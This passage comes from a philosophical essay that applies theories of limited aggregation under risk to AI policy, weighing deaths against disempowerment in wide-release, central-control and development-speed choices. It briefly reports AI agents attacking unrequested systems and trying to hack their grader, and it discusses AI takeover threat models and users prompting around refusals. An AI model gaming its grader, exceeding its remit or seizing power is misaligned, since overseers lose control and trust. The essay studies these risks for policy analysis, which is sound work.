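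Suppose, however, that *w* is 0.02 and that a claim this weak doesn't count against death. On an ex post view that discounts both kinds of claim by the same 5%, each disempowerment claim is still only a fiftieth as strong as a death claim, so the governments should prevent the deaths. On an ex ante view, they should prevent the disempowerment, because each person's expected loss is 0.001 from disempowerment and only 0.000625 from death. All 8 billion people would therefore prefer the risk of death to the risk of disempowerment, which is the opposite of what the ex post view recommends.

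Each person gives up 0.000375 of a life in expectation, or about eight good days for someone with sixty years ahead of her. Across 8 billion people, that adds up to the equivalent of three million lives.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve could reply that people agree only because they don't know who the victims will be. If someone published a list of the victims' names, the 100 million people on it would object. Suppose a single event, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, would trigger whichever threat the governments had left in place. If the event happened, fully informed governments would want to have prevented the deaths, and if it didn't, their choice would make no difference. Preventing the deaths is therefore the only choice they could be sure they wouldn't want to change, and a second part of the Principle of Full Information tells them to make it.

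The argument no longer works if the two threats have separate causes. There is then a 4.75% chance that only the disempowerment would have happened, in which case governments that had removed the threat of death would have removed the wrong threat. The principle gives no verdict here. We could decide which claims count in each future separately, then weight the futures by their probability. The disempowerment claims count in the futures where nobody was going to die, so they total 0.0475 × 160 million = 7.6 million, against 0.05 × 100 million = 5 million for the deaths. By this method, the governments should prevent the disempowerment.

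Francis describes this method but finds it very implausible and knows of nobody who accepts it. It does seem strange for the right policy to depend on whether two disasters share a cause when the size and probability of each stay the same. But without such a method, the argument from full information supports the ex post verdict only when the disasters share a cause.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that a government would violate anyone's autonomy by overruling what everybody wants. On their account, autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make, and Teresa's medicines belong to her. They accept that someone acting as people's agent may have good reason to follow their wishes. In their view, public health officials are partly such agents, but are also responsible for distributing health fairly. Governments have both roles too, but their power over AI policy isn't private property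 like Teresa's medicines. If 8 billion people would all accept a one-in-1,600 risk of death to keep control of their societies, a government that refuses to let them is already taking that control away.

Francis raises a further objection to the ex post view, using a lottery with a hundred million tickets in which the holder of the winning ticket dies. Ninety-nine million people have each been forced to take one ticket. We can either stop the lottery or prevent ninety-nine million other people from each breaking a finger. Someone will almost certainly die if the lottery goes ahead, so on the ex post view the broken fingers don't count. But if Bill were the only person with a ticket, we could surely prevent the broken fingers rather than stop the lottery, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital at a tiny risk to pedestrians. Nobody in the larger lottery runs a greater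 risk than Bill does. The ex post view therefore disregards the fingers only by adding many people's small risks together and treating the total as one person's strong claim, which limited aggregation was supposed to rule out.

The ex ante view has the opposite weakness. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) raises the question of how it would differ from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the second example it doesn't differ, since pure aggregation also gives a break-even weight of 0.0125. A one-in-8-billion risk of death also shortens a twenty-year-old's expected life by only about a quarter of a second, so everyone would accept it to avoid a headache. Governments that judged ex ante would therefore let one random person die to spare 8 billion people a headache.

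### Horton's corridor

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that limited aggregation can't satisfactorily account for such cases. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, restates the argument using three situations. In the first, you can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, but doing so carries a one-in-a-zillion chance of killing somebody else. You should snap, just as you should be willing to drive to the pharmacy for him. In the second, snapping would cure a zillion headaches but kill one person at random, and most defenders of limited aggregation would say that you must not snap.

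In the third case, you walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person a ticket in a zillion-ticket lottery whose winner dies. Pressing any one button seems like the first snap, and pressing them all has the same result as the second. So it seems you should press each button but must not press them all.

Officials could make a similar series of choices without noticing. Suppose that keeping humans in charge of a town's ambulance service, instead of handing it to a slightly more reliable AI system, adds a tiny risk that some patient dies. Each town might reasonably accept that risk to keep control of its service. If a million towns do so, several deaths may be almost certain.

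Someone who judges ex ante can accept pressing every button, because each person's risk stays tiny. Horton thinks it would be bizarre to let headaches outweigh a random death while giving a named person's life absolute priority over headaches. Francis replies that we already make this distinction. By a rough estimate, pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems kills 100 to 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that we must stop making them. If making them instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. Francis describes people's reactions fairly, though some of the difference may come from how easily we ignore pollution.

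Wu shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on risk. Suppose you must make these choices:

- On Monday, you can save two lives or 40 arms.
- On Tuesday, you can save 80 arms or 1,600 fingers.
- On Wednesday, you can save 3,200 fingers or one life.

A typical defender of limited aggregation would save the 40 arms, the 1,600 fingers and the one life. The opposite choices would have saved 80 arms, 3,200 fingers and two lives, twice as many of each.

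Wu concludes that we should reject the principles that take us from each choice to the whole series. These principles also conflict with judgements that have nothing to do with aggregation. For example, you should suffer one more second of great pain if it would spare a hundred people an hour of it. But morality can't require you to suffer for decades to spare many people an hour each, even though those decades are made up of such seconds.

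If Wu is right, Horton's corridor doesn't refute limited aggregation, but governments would have to judge the towns' ambulance decisions together, just as they would have to judge the steps of gradual disempowerment together. The three-day case is still embarrassing, because someone who judged every day correctly would save only half as many people from each harm.

### When the likely dead are an identifiable minority

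The 100 million victims were chosen at random from the whole world, but real disasters rarely put everyone at equal risk. If an AI-related attack shut down electricity and transport, people who need insulin or dialysis would be more likely to die than their neighbours. Suppose everyone knows that all the victims would come from a particular group. The table uses the same 5% chance, 100 million deaths and disempowerment weight of 0.02. It also assumes that a claim counts only if it is at least a twentieth as strong as the strongest claim against it.

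| Size of the group at risk | Each member's risk of death | Member's claim to prevent the deaths | Other people's claim to prevent disempowerment | Ex ante verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.0625% | None | No one is outside the group | Prevent disempowerment |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.001 | Prevent disempowerment |
| 500 million | 1% | 0.009 | 0.001 | Prevent disempowerment |
| 200 million | 2.5% | 0.024 | 0.001 | Prevent the deaths |
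| 100 million | 5% | 0.049 | 0.001 | Prevent the deaths |

Each member's claim is her risk of death minus the 0.001 she would lose from the risk of disempowerment. When the whole world is at risk of death, her risk of death is smaller than that loss, so she prefers to prevent disempowerment. The expected number of deaths is five million in every row, so each member's risk of death, and with it her claim, grows as the group shrinks. At about 238 million people, the members' claims are strong enough that everyone else's stop counting.

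So when the likely dead are a small enough minority, ex ante and ex post views agree that the governments should prevent the deaths. The change is justified because each person accepts a risk that everyone shares to protect her own freedom, whereas if only people on dialysis run the risk, the rest of the world keeps its freedom by endangering them. Walen proposes using the ex ante model where everyone's claims align and a different model where they conflict, which would fit the top and bottom rows.

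Deciding what to do is harder when the victims are a definite group but nobody can tell who belongs to it. Suppose an engineered disease would kill only people with a certain gene, and no test for the gene exists. Frick would treat this like the top row, because he thinks each person has a claim against a small risk if we can't identify the victims or could do so only at excessive cost. Steuwer would treat it like the bottom row, because the carriers already exist and each faces a 5% risk of death whether or not we know who they are. Steuwer would reduce everyone's claim to one against a 1-in-1,600 risk only if a truly random process would pick the victims.

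Steuwer argues that a policy must be justifiable to each person, even if we can't find her and tell her why. Suppose a doctor must give two unconscious patients the same treatment. She knows that they have different diseases and that the treatment will help one and harm the other, but not which patient has which disease. Their prospects are identical, but she would be deceiving herself if she concluded that their interests don't conflict. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* similarly argues that the ex ante Pareto principle is not completely defined, since a person's prospects can depend on how we describe her.

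Steuwer's view seems better than Frick's for our purposes, because on Frick's view what the governments owe the carriers could depend on the price of a genetic test. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, also objects that ex ante views treat irrelevant information about identity as morally significant, and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. But even Steuwer's view counts 7.9 billion people's claims when a random process determines who the victims are and ignores them when a gene does. Someone who thinks Otsuka is right about the roulette wheel won't accept that difference.

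### Very small reductions in risk

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) uses an example to show why people's claims to have a catastrophe prevented may be weak. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for treatment that would save ten patients from certain death or fund AI security research that would reduce a country's risk of a fatal catastrophe from one in a million to five in ten million. The country has 100 million people, so the research would save fifty lives in expectation.

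Ex ante, each citizen's chance of survival rises by five in ten million. For someone with sixty years ahead of her, this is worth about sixteen minutes of expected life. Curran tests the relevance of such a small claim with the case of Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a road. If Harry crosses, there is a very small risk that a car he can't see will kill him. He should cross anyway, so a claim to avoid such a tiny risk doesn't count against the child's claim to be saved from likely death.

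Curran accepts that judging ex post helps the citizens if each runs a separate risk, because Arthur could then tell the patients that he expected to save about fifty other people, and fifty lives are more than ten. But an AI catastrophe would probably kill everyone in the country or no one. Arthur's donation therefore has a 99.99995% chance of saving nobody, and discounting each citizen's claim accordingly leaves it as weak as before. Steuwer makes a similar point about a gas with a one-in-forty-million chance of killing everyone in California. The expected number of deaths is one, as with the roulette wheel, but each person has only a minute claim, whether judged ex ante or ex post.

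We could avoid this result by deciding which claims count before discounting any of them. Both sides would then have claims against death, and the citizens' claims would count. Curran replies that the islander's undiscounted claim against death would then exclude the passengers' claims, so nobody could use the flight path.

Francis avoids both results by separating three things "strength" can mean. The size of the harm a person might suffer determines whether her claim can count against a stronger one. Her expected loss determines how much her claim adds to the total and which weaker claims it can exclude. The islander's claim is too weak to exclude the passengers', but the citizens' claims can still count against the patients'. On this view, Arthur should fund the research. Kelleher likewise thinks tiny risks are a reason to ask which goods are relevant, rather than which claims are.

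Even if Curran is right about Arthur, the argument doesn't carry over to every large risk to people now alive. The argument depends on how much an intervention reduces the risk, whatever the initial risk, and Curran expects small reductions mainly because we have little control over the far future. A group of governments deciding whether to allow a technology may have much more control over the next few decades. If they could remove a 5% chance that everyone dies, each twenty-year-old would gain three good years in expectation. Hardly anyone would say that a person must accept a one-in-twenty chance of death to save a stranger, so these people's claims to be spared the risk would count even against deaths that are certain.

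Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI risk would beat anti-malaria charities if the danger to living people were high enough and the work reduced it enough. It adds that people commonly assume a reduction of about one in 10,000. A reduction that small is worth only two good days to a twenty-year-old, and it probably wouldn't count against a certain death.

The random 100 million are a harder case. If the governments could either remove that threat or save one named patient from certain death, each person's one-in-1,600 risk might not count against the patient's claim. An ex ante view could then imply that they should save one person instead of an expected five million. Frick accepts that other reasons, based on people's well-being, can favour the unnamed victims. Francis replies that these reasons would have to let us add up deaths but not headaches, so we would still need a theory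 of limited aggregation under risk.

Curran's argument matters less for a choice between preventing deaths and preventing disempowerment, because both are usually risks. If a policy lowers the chance of each by the same tiny amount, the claims on both sides weaken, but their relative strength doesn't change.

Unequal chances do change the result. Suppose a million people each face a 1% risk of death, and a billion others are certain to face political disempowerment, each with a claim of the same weight as Marta's, 0.01. If we discount claims for probability before testing relevance, each claim on either side has a strength of 0.01, so Marta's claim counts. The billion claims then outweigh the million by 10 million to 10,000. If we test relevance first, we compare her claim with a full claim against death. Hers then probably doesn't count, so the governments should protect the million. Discounting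 first seems right here. Perhaps Marta should give up political control to save a stranger's life, but it is much less clear that she should give it up for sixty years to spare him a 1% risk of death.

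## Applying the method to choices of AI policy

A policy that lowers the risk of one catastrophe can raise the risk of another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes how this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI, whose goals differ from the ones its designers intended, might take power from humanity. An aligned AGI does what certain people want, and those people might use it to take power from everyone else.

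Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think we are bound to face one catastrophe or the other. An AGI that served the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out. In practice, though, they think many current techniques for aligning AI also make misuse easier. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to a poisoner, and a small amount of further training can remove its tendency to refuse. A partly aligned system might even carry both risks, because it could still seize power and would also be obedient enough to help somebody cause a disaster.

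We therefore have to estimate how a policy changes both risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a new alignment technique would lower the chance of a takeover by AI systems from 5% to 2% but raise the chance of a worldwide human dictatorship from 1% to 3%. A takeover would kill half of all people and leave the rest in the position of the unhappy Ines, whose claim has a weight of 0.3. The dictatorship would put everyone in her position.

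Each person would then lose 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 of a life in a takeover and 0.3 under the dictatorship. The technique lowers her expected loss from takeover by 0.03 × 0.65 = 0.0195 of a life and raises her expected loss from dictatorship by 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, so it is worth using. It would stop being worth using if it raised the chance of dictatorship by more than 6.5 percentage points, a limit that an official who looked only at takeover would miss.

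### Wide release or central control

The first pair of policies concerns who may have the most capable models. Under wide release, developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can run and alter the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this the form of release most open to catastrophic misuse. Under central control, a few companies or a government agency keep the most capable models to themselves.

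Members of the US Congress have proposed three laws that would move some way towards central control. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

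These bills are much milder than the central control in our example. None of them overrides stronger state laws, and Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and limits the emergency power to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But stopping a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count designers among the people who might misuse AGI. A law that covered only public release could leave a company with a model nobody else had. The SAFE AI Act's tests of internal use partly address this.

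The numbers in this example are illustrative. Choosing wide release over central control adds a 2% chance that somebody uses a model to start an epidemic that kills 400 million people at random. It also removes a 4% chance that whoever holds the models disempowers the world's 8 billion people for life. The expected number of deaths from the epidemic is 0.02 × 400 million = 8 million. The expected loss from disempowerment, measured in deaths, is 0.04 × 8 billion × *w*, or 320 million × *w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.025.

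| What central control might lead to | Expected loss, in deaths | Does it count against a death? | Better policy, judged ex post | Better policy, judged ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political disempowerment (Marta) | 3.2 million | Probably not; yes by Nussbaum's list | Central control, whether or not it counts | Central control |
| Dependence (Daniel) | 16 million | Borderline | Wide release if it counts; otherwise central control | Wide release |
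| Subjection (Ines, contented) | 6.4 million | Yes for Liao and Lim; for Voorhoeve, only if the value of choice counts | Central control, unless her lost choices add to her weight | Central control, with the same exception |
| Subjection (Ines, unhappy) | 96 million | Yes; Kamm may exclude it | Wide release, unless it doesn't count | Wide release |

With these numbers, we need to settle whether Daniel's claim is relevant, but not whether Marta's is, because 3.2 million is less than 8 million even if hers is relevant. Judged ex ante, each person would lose an expected 0.001 of a life to the epidemic under wide release and 0.002 to dependence under central control, so everyone prefers wide release and nobody's claim opposes anyone else's. Judged ex post, people will die in the epidemic, and if dependence is irrelevant to death, the governments should keep the models under central control. Daniel's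 claim looks a little stronger if we discount claims for probability before testing whether they are relevant. Dependence is twice as likely as the epidemic, so his claim becomes a tenth as strong as a death claim instead of a twentieth.

Suppose all the victims of an epidemic would be among a billion people in countries with few hospitals. Each of them has a 0.8% risk of death, which gives them a claim of 0.006 to central control after the risk of dependence is subtracted. The other 7 billion people each have a claim of 0.002 to wide release. On most standards, a claim counts if it is a third as strong as the one it competes with, so the smaller claims can be added together. They total 14 million, against 6 million for central control, which favors wide release. But if central control lay with one rich country, the billion might reasonably say that they were being asked to die so that people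 elsewhere could stay free of a government none of them had elected.

### What would change the answer

The break-even weight depends on three guesses. It equals the extra chance of an epidemic times the share of people it would kill, divided by the extra chance of disempowerment.

The first guess might be too high. Central control wouldn't remove the risk of misuse, because thieves can steal weights, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that companies have so far failed to stop users from using prompts to get around their models' refusals. Two studies they cite also found no significant difference in how workable people's plans for a biological attack were when they had access to a language model, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention later evidence that models had become more useful. If central control removed only half of the extra risk, the break-even weight would fall to 0.0125,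 and even the contented Ines's weight of 0.02 would favour wide release.

The second figure could be too low. An epidemic that killed a quarter of humanity would raise the break-even weight to 0.125. Daniel's claim would then weigh too little to favour wide release, and only the unhappy Ines's claim would favour it.

The third guess depends on how separate the two dangers are. Bales argues that harms from AI could interact and do much more damage together than each would do alone, and mentions both the spread of biological weapons and surveillance that helps states identify protesters. In our case, a government frightened by an epidemic might take emergency powers and keep them, so wide release could also lead to disempowerment. If half of the epidemics ended this way, central control would add only 3 percentage points to the risk of disempowerment, and the break-even weight would rise to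 0.033.

Each policy may also kill some people and disempower others, and we have compared only the differences between the policies. Hart's rule allows this, but anyone who accepts Steuwer's veto for dying people would have to list every death under each policy before subtracting anything.

Governments could also choose something in between. A company can let people type to a model without giving them the special access needed to retrain it or the weights needed to edit its internal workings, though they could still try to trick it. Dividing control among several companies, courts and outside inspectors might lower the chance of a dictatorship without publishing anything. If such a policy removed most of both risks, governments wouldn't have to choose between the million and the billion.

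### Fast or slow development

The second pair concerns speed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used the time to improve alignment.

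In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors, but he opposes a general pause. The essay recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build better ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting regulators limit how fast capabilities grow, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

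Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, a 14-day wait is like slowing to about 85, but the driver ought to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level, and six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days.

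Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a passage in which Stuart Russell wrote that someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds. That is about 9 million people a year. If AI were going to cure cancer, slowing its development enough to delay the cure by a year might result in those 9 million deaths. At the same rate, a delay of 14 days would result in about 350,000 deaths, and one of 60 to 90 days in between 1.5 and 2.2 million.

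These figures are upper limits for cancer, since no cure reaches everyone on its first day. Anthropic's 14-day rule would probably lead to far fewer deaths than these figures. It forbids using a new model to improve future models, but the company's scientists could use the new model for cancer research straight away.

Suppose each cancer death means a loss of 10 good years, because most patients are old, and a takeover would kill half of humanity, with an average loss of 40 good years each. The survivors would live like the unhappy Ines. Delaying by a year would then lose 90 million good years, while a takeover would lose 160 billion through deaths and 48 billion through subjection. Slowing down by a year is worth it if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than 90 million / 208 billion, or about 0.04 percentage points (one chance in 2,300). If other cures would have saved another four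 times as many people, the figure would be about 0.2 points.

| What a takeover would do | Smallest cut in takeover risk that justifies the delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 0.03 |
| Kill half and subject the rest | 0.04 |
| Kill nobody and subject everyone | 0.09 |
| Kill nobody and make everyone dependent | 0.6, if dependence counts |
| Kill nobody and disempower everyone politically | 2.8, if political disempowerment counts |

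The top two rows hardly depend on limited aggregation, because both sides involve deaths, which every standard counts. Redwood Research's forecast that a takeover would probably kill a large fraction of people, but not all, would put us near the second row. Whether disempowerment is relevant matters only if a takeover would leave nearly everyone alive.

Even then, the claims are closer in strength than they first appear. A man who dies of cancer at seventy loses 10 good years after having had 70. Ines, when she is unhappy, loses 18 good years and ends up with 62. By ARC's measure, her claim against subjection is stronger than his claim against death, though Kamm would object to comparing them in years. Some cancer patients are also children, whose claims are as strong as any claim can be. On a reading that measures every claim against the strongest one in the choice, the claim of a single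 child with leukaemia could exclude the claims of a billion people like Marta.

### Patients we can name

Risk matters more here than in the first pair. Suppose that slowing down would lower the chance of a takeover by a full percentage point, far more than it needs to be the better choice when everyone's gains and losses are added up. Each person gains 0.01 × 0.65 × 40 = 0.26 good years, or about 95 days. A cancer patient whom the earlier cure would certainly have saved loses 10 years. If a claim counts only when it is at least a twentieth as strong as the competing claim, then, judged ex ante, nobody's 95 days count against the patient's 10 years, and governments should go fast. Going fast would save 9 million people but lead to 40 million deaths in expectation. The other claims start to count only when slowing down cuts the risk of takeover by about 1.9 percentage points.

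It is hard to accept that governments should let 40 million people die in expectation for this reason, but an ex ante theorist can partly defend it. If cures are five to ten years away, most of the people who would die in the lost year aren't ill yet. Each person alive has roughly a one-in-900 chance of being one of them, which is equivalent to losing about 4 days of good life, much less than 95. On these averages, almost everyone has better prospects if development slows.

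Older people might still disagree. A seventy-year-old woman with ten years to live and a 1% chance of dying of cancer during the year of delay gains, in expectation, about 36 days from the earlier cure and only 24 from the lower risk of takeover. A twenty-year-old man gains about 142 days from the lower risk. Both claims count, and his is much stronger, but she has a real reason to want speed.

### How likely is takeover?

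Slowing down can't remove more risk than there is, so its benefit also depends on how likely a takeover would be without it. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments fail to show that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. These arguments start from instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. But money would help Thorstad with many goals too, and it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. To predict catastrophe, we need the much stronger claim that a wide range of systems would pursue power so far, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower everyone.

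Part of Thorstad's evidence is a conversation in which GPT-4o, asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to give people tumours for research. This is weak evidence about what systems do when they act on their own. In the September essay, Amodei describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The incident shows agents pursuing a goal by means their developers never wanted, though nobody was hurt and it doesn't show that AI systems would take over the world.

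If Thorstad's argument succeeds, it removes a reason to expect takeover but gives no reason to think takeover impossible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare our position to learning that aliens with the power to enslave us are on their way. We would worry even if we knew nothing about their intentions. For the calculation, the question is whether anyone can be confident that a year's delay would reduce the risk by less than one chance in 2,300. They would have to be either nearly certain that takeover won't happen or convinced, as Häggström is about the 14 days, that the delay is too short to help.

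Slowing down also risks disempowerment, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause. Suppose again that a delay lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point, which saves each person 0.0065 of a life. If an authoritarian victory would leave everyone like the unhappy Ines, the delay stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of such a victory by about 2.2 points. If it would leave everyone like Daniel, the threshold is 13 points. How much a delay would raise that chance is probably the most important number in the second pair, and it depends on how far behind other countries are and whether they would slow down too.

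### Imposing a risk, and consent

The calculations give deaths the same weight whatever their cause. But many people think we have a stricter duty not to harm someone than to save her, and Voorhoeve defends ARC only for harms that occur naturally. The patients' cancer is a natural harm, whereas a takeover would come from something companies built. This difference favours slowing down, since going fast imposes a risk on 8 billion people, while slowing down fails to rescue 9 million.

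A government that restrains AI companies does more than decline to help the patients, because it stops others from helping them. But such interference can be permissible. Police may stop a surgeon who is speeding through a crowded street to reach an operation, even if her patient dies, because her speeding endangers bystanders. Fast AI development also endangers people who have nothing to do with the rescue.

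In the first pair, the distinction counts against central control. If the government holds the models, it would do the disempowering, whereas under wide release a terrorist would do the killing. If we double the weight of harms the government inflicts, the break-even weight falls from 0.025 to 0.0125. Kamm's suggestion that imposing a harm can make it relevant could matter more, since it might let Daniel's or even Marta's claim count. Nobody has worked out how much extra weight an imposed harm should get. Some philosophers would instead treat the duty not to impose it as a limit on what the sum may justify, which no multiplier can express.

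The people at risk also haven't consented. A dying patient may accept a risky experimental drug, but she can't accept a risk of takeover on her neighbours' behalf. The ex ante arguments show at most that people would agree to a policy if they understood their prospects, not that they have agreed. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which American voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. That is some evidence of what American voters want, but most of the people at risk live elsewhere. Giving people a real say takes time, which Amodei offers as a further reason for pacing development.

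### Whether a loss can be reversed

We have assumed that disempowerment lasts for life, but people might manage to end it. Suppose a regime of central control has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. Someone who is twenty when it begins would expect to spend about 19 of the next 60 years under it. Daniel's weight then falls from 0.05 to about 0.016. This is below the break-even weight, so the governments should now choose central control in the first pair.

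When we expect to know much more in a few years, we have a reason to prefer policies we can reverse. A government can lift a licensing rule next year, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. A government can also speed development up again after a pause, though this won't help patients who died in the meantime.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes such a bill, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This could make a takeover by AI systems less likely or shorter, if the switch still worked when needed. It would do little for Daniel, because the people who control his payments would probably control the switch too. Central control may become harder to reverse every year it lasts, as officials learn to use it and rivals lose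 the means to resist. Assuming a constant 5% chance of collapse could therefore be much too optimistic.

### Disempowerment and later deaths

People without power are also less able to protect their own lives. Marta couldn't stop her rulers if they blundered into a war or no longer cared whether people ate.

Suppose that political disempowerment adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that she is killed. Over sixty years, her chance of dying this way is nearly 6%, and she loses about 1.8 good years in expectation. This raises her weight from 0.01 to 0.04. In the first pair, her new weight is above the break-even weight of 0.025, so the verdict reverses, as long as her claim counts.

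It is also more likely to count. If Marta faces a 6% chance of being killed unless she moves abroad, it is much less clear that she must stay and pay for the stranger's operation. So for anyone who thinks unaccountable rulers are dangerous, the difference between Marta's claim and a claim against death is partly a difference in when the death would come. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, however, and rulers with very capable AI might keep people safer than elected governments do. Anyone who believes that should use the same method to give Marta's claim less weight.

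### A checklist of errors

| Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Treating humanity's loss as each person's claim | A living person's claim grows when someone raises the estimate of how many people will live in future centuries |
| Using one word for several losses | The argument describes Ines's life, but the number of people affected includes everyone like Marta |
| Adding before testing relevance | Enough headaches, or enough waits for permission to paint a door, outweigh a death |
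| Taking a large total as proof that a claim counts | Someone defends the relevance of Marta's claim by pointing out that there are 8 billion people like her |
| Comparing a policy with a world free of risk | The sum includes the whole risk of takeover, though the other policy would remove only a little of it |
| Changing one risk and holding the other fixed | A safety measure looks free because nobody has asked who would control the safer system |
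| Judging one side ex ante and the other ex post | Cancer patients appear as 9 million deaths, and victims of a takeover as people with a tiny risk each |
| Judging a long process one step at a time | Every ministry finds that its own decision is harmless, and citizens end up with no control |
| Counting the same death twice | A later killing appears both in Marta's weight and in the policy's expected deaths |
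| Leaving out a middle policy | The analysis offers only publication of the weights or a monopoly over them |
| Trusting the last decimal place | The verdict reverses when a guessed probability doubles, and the analyst reports it without saying so |
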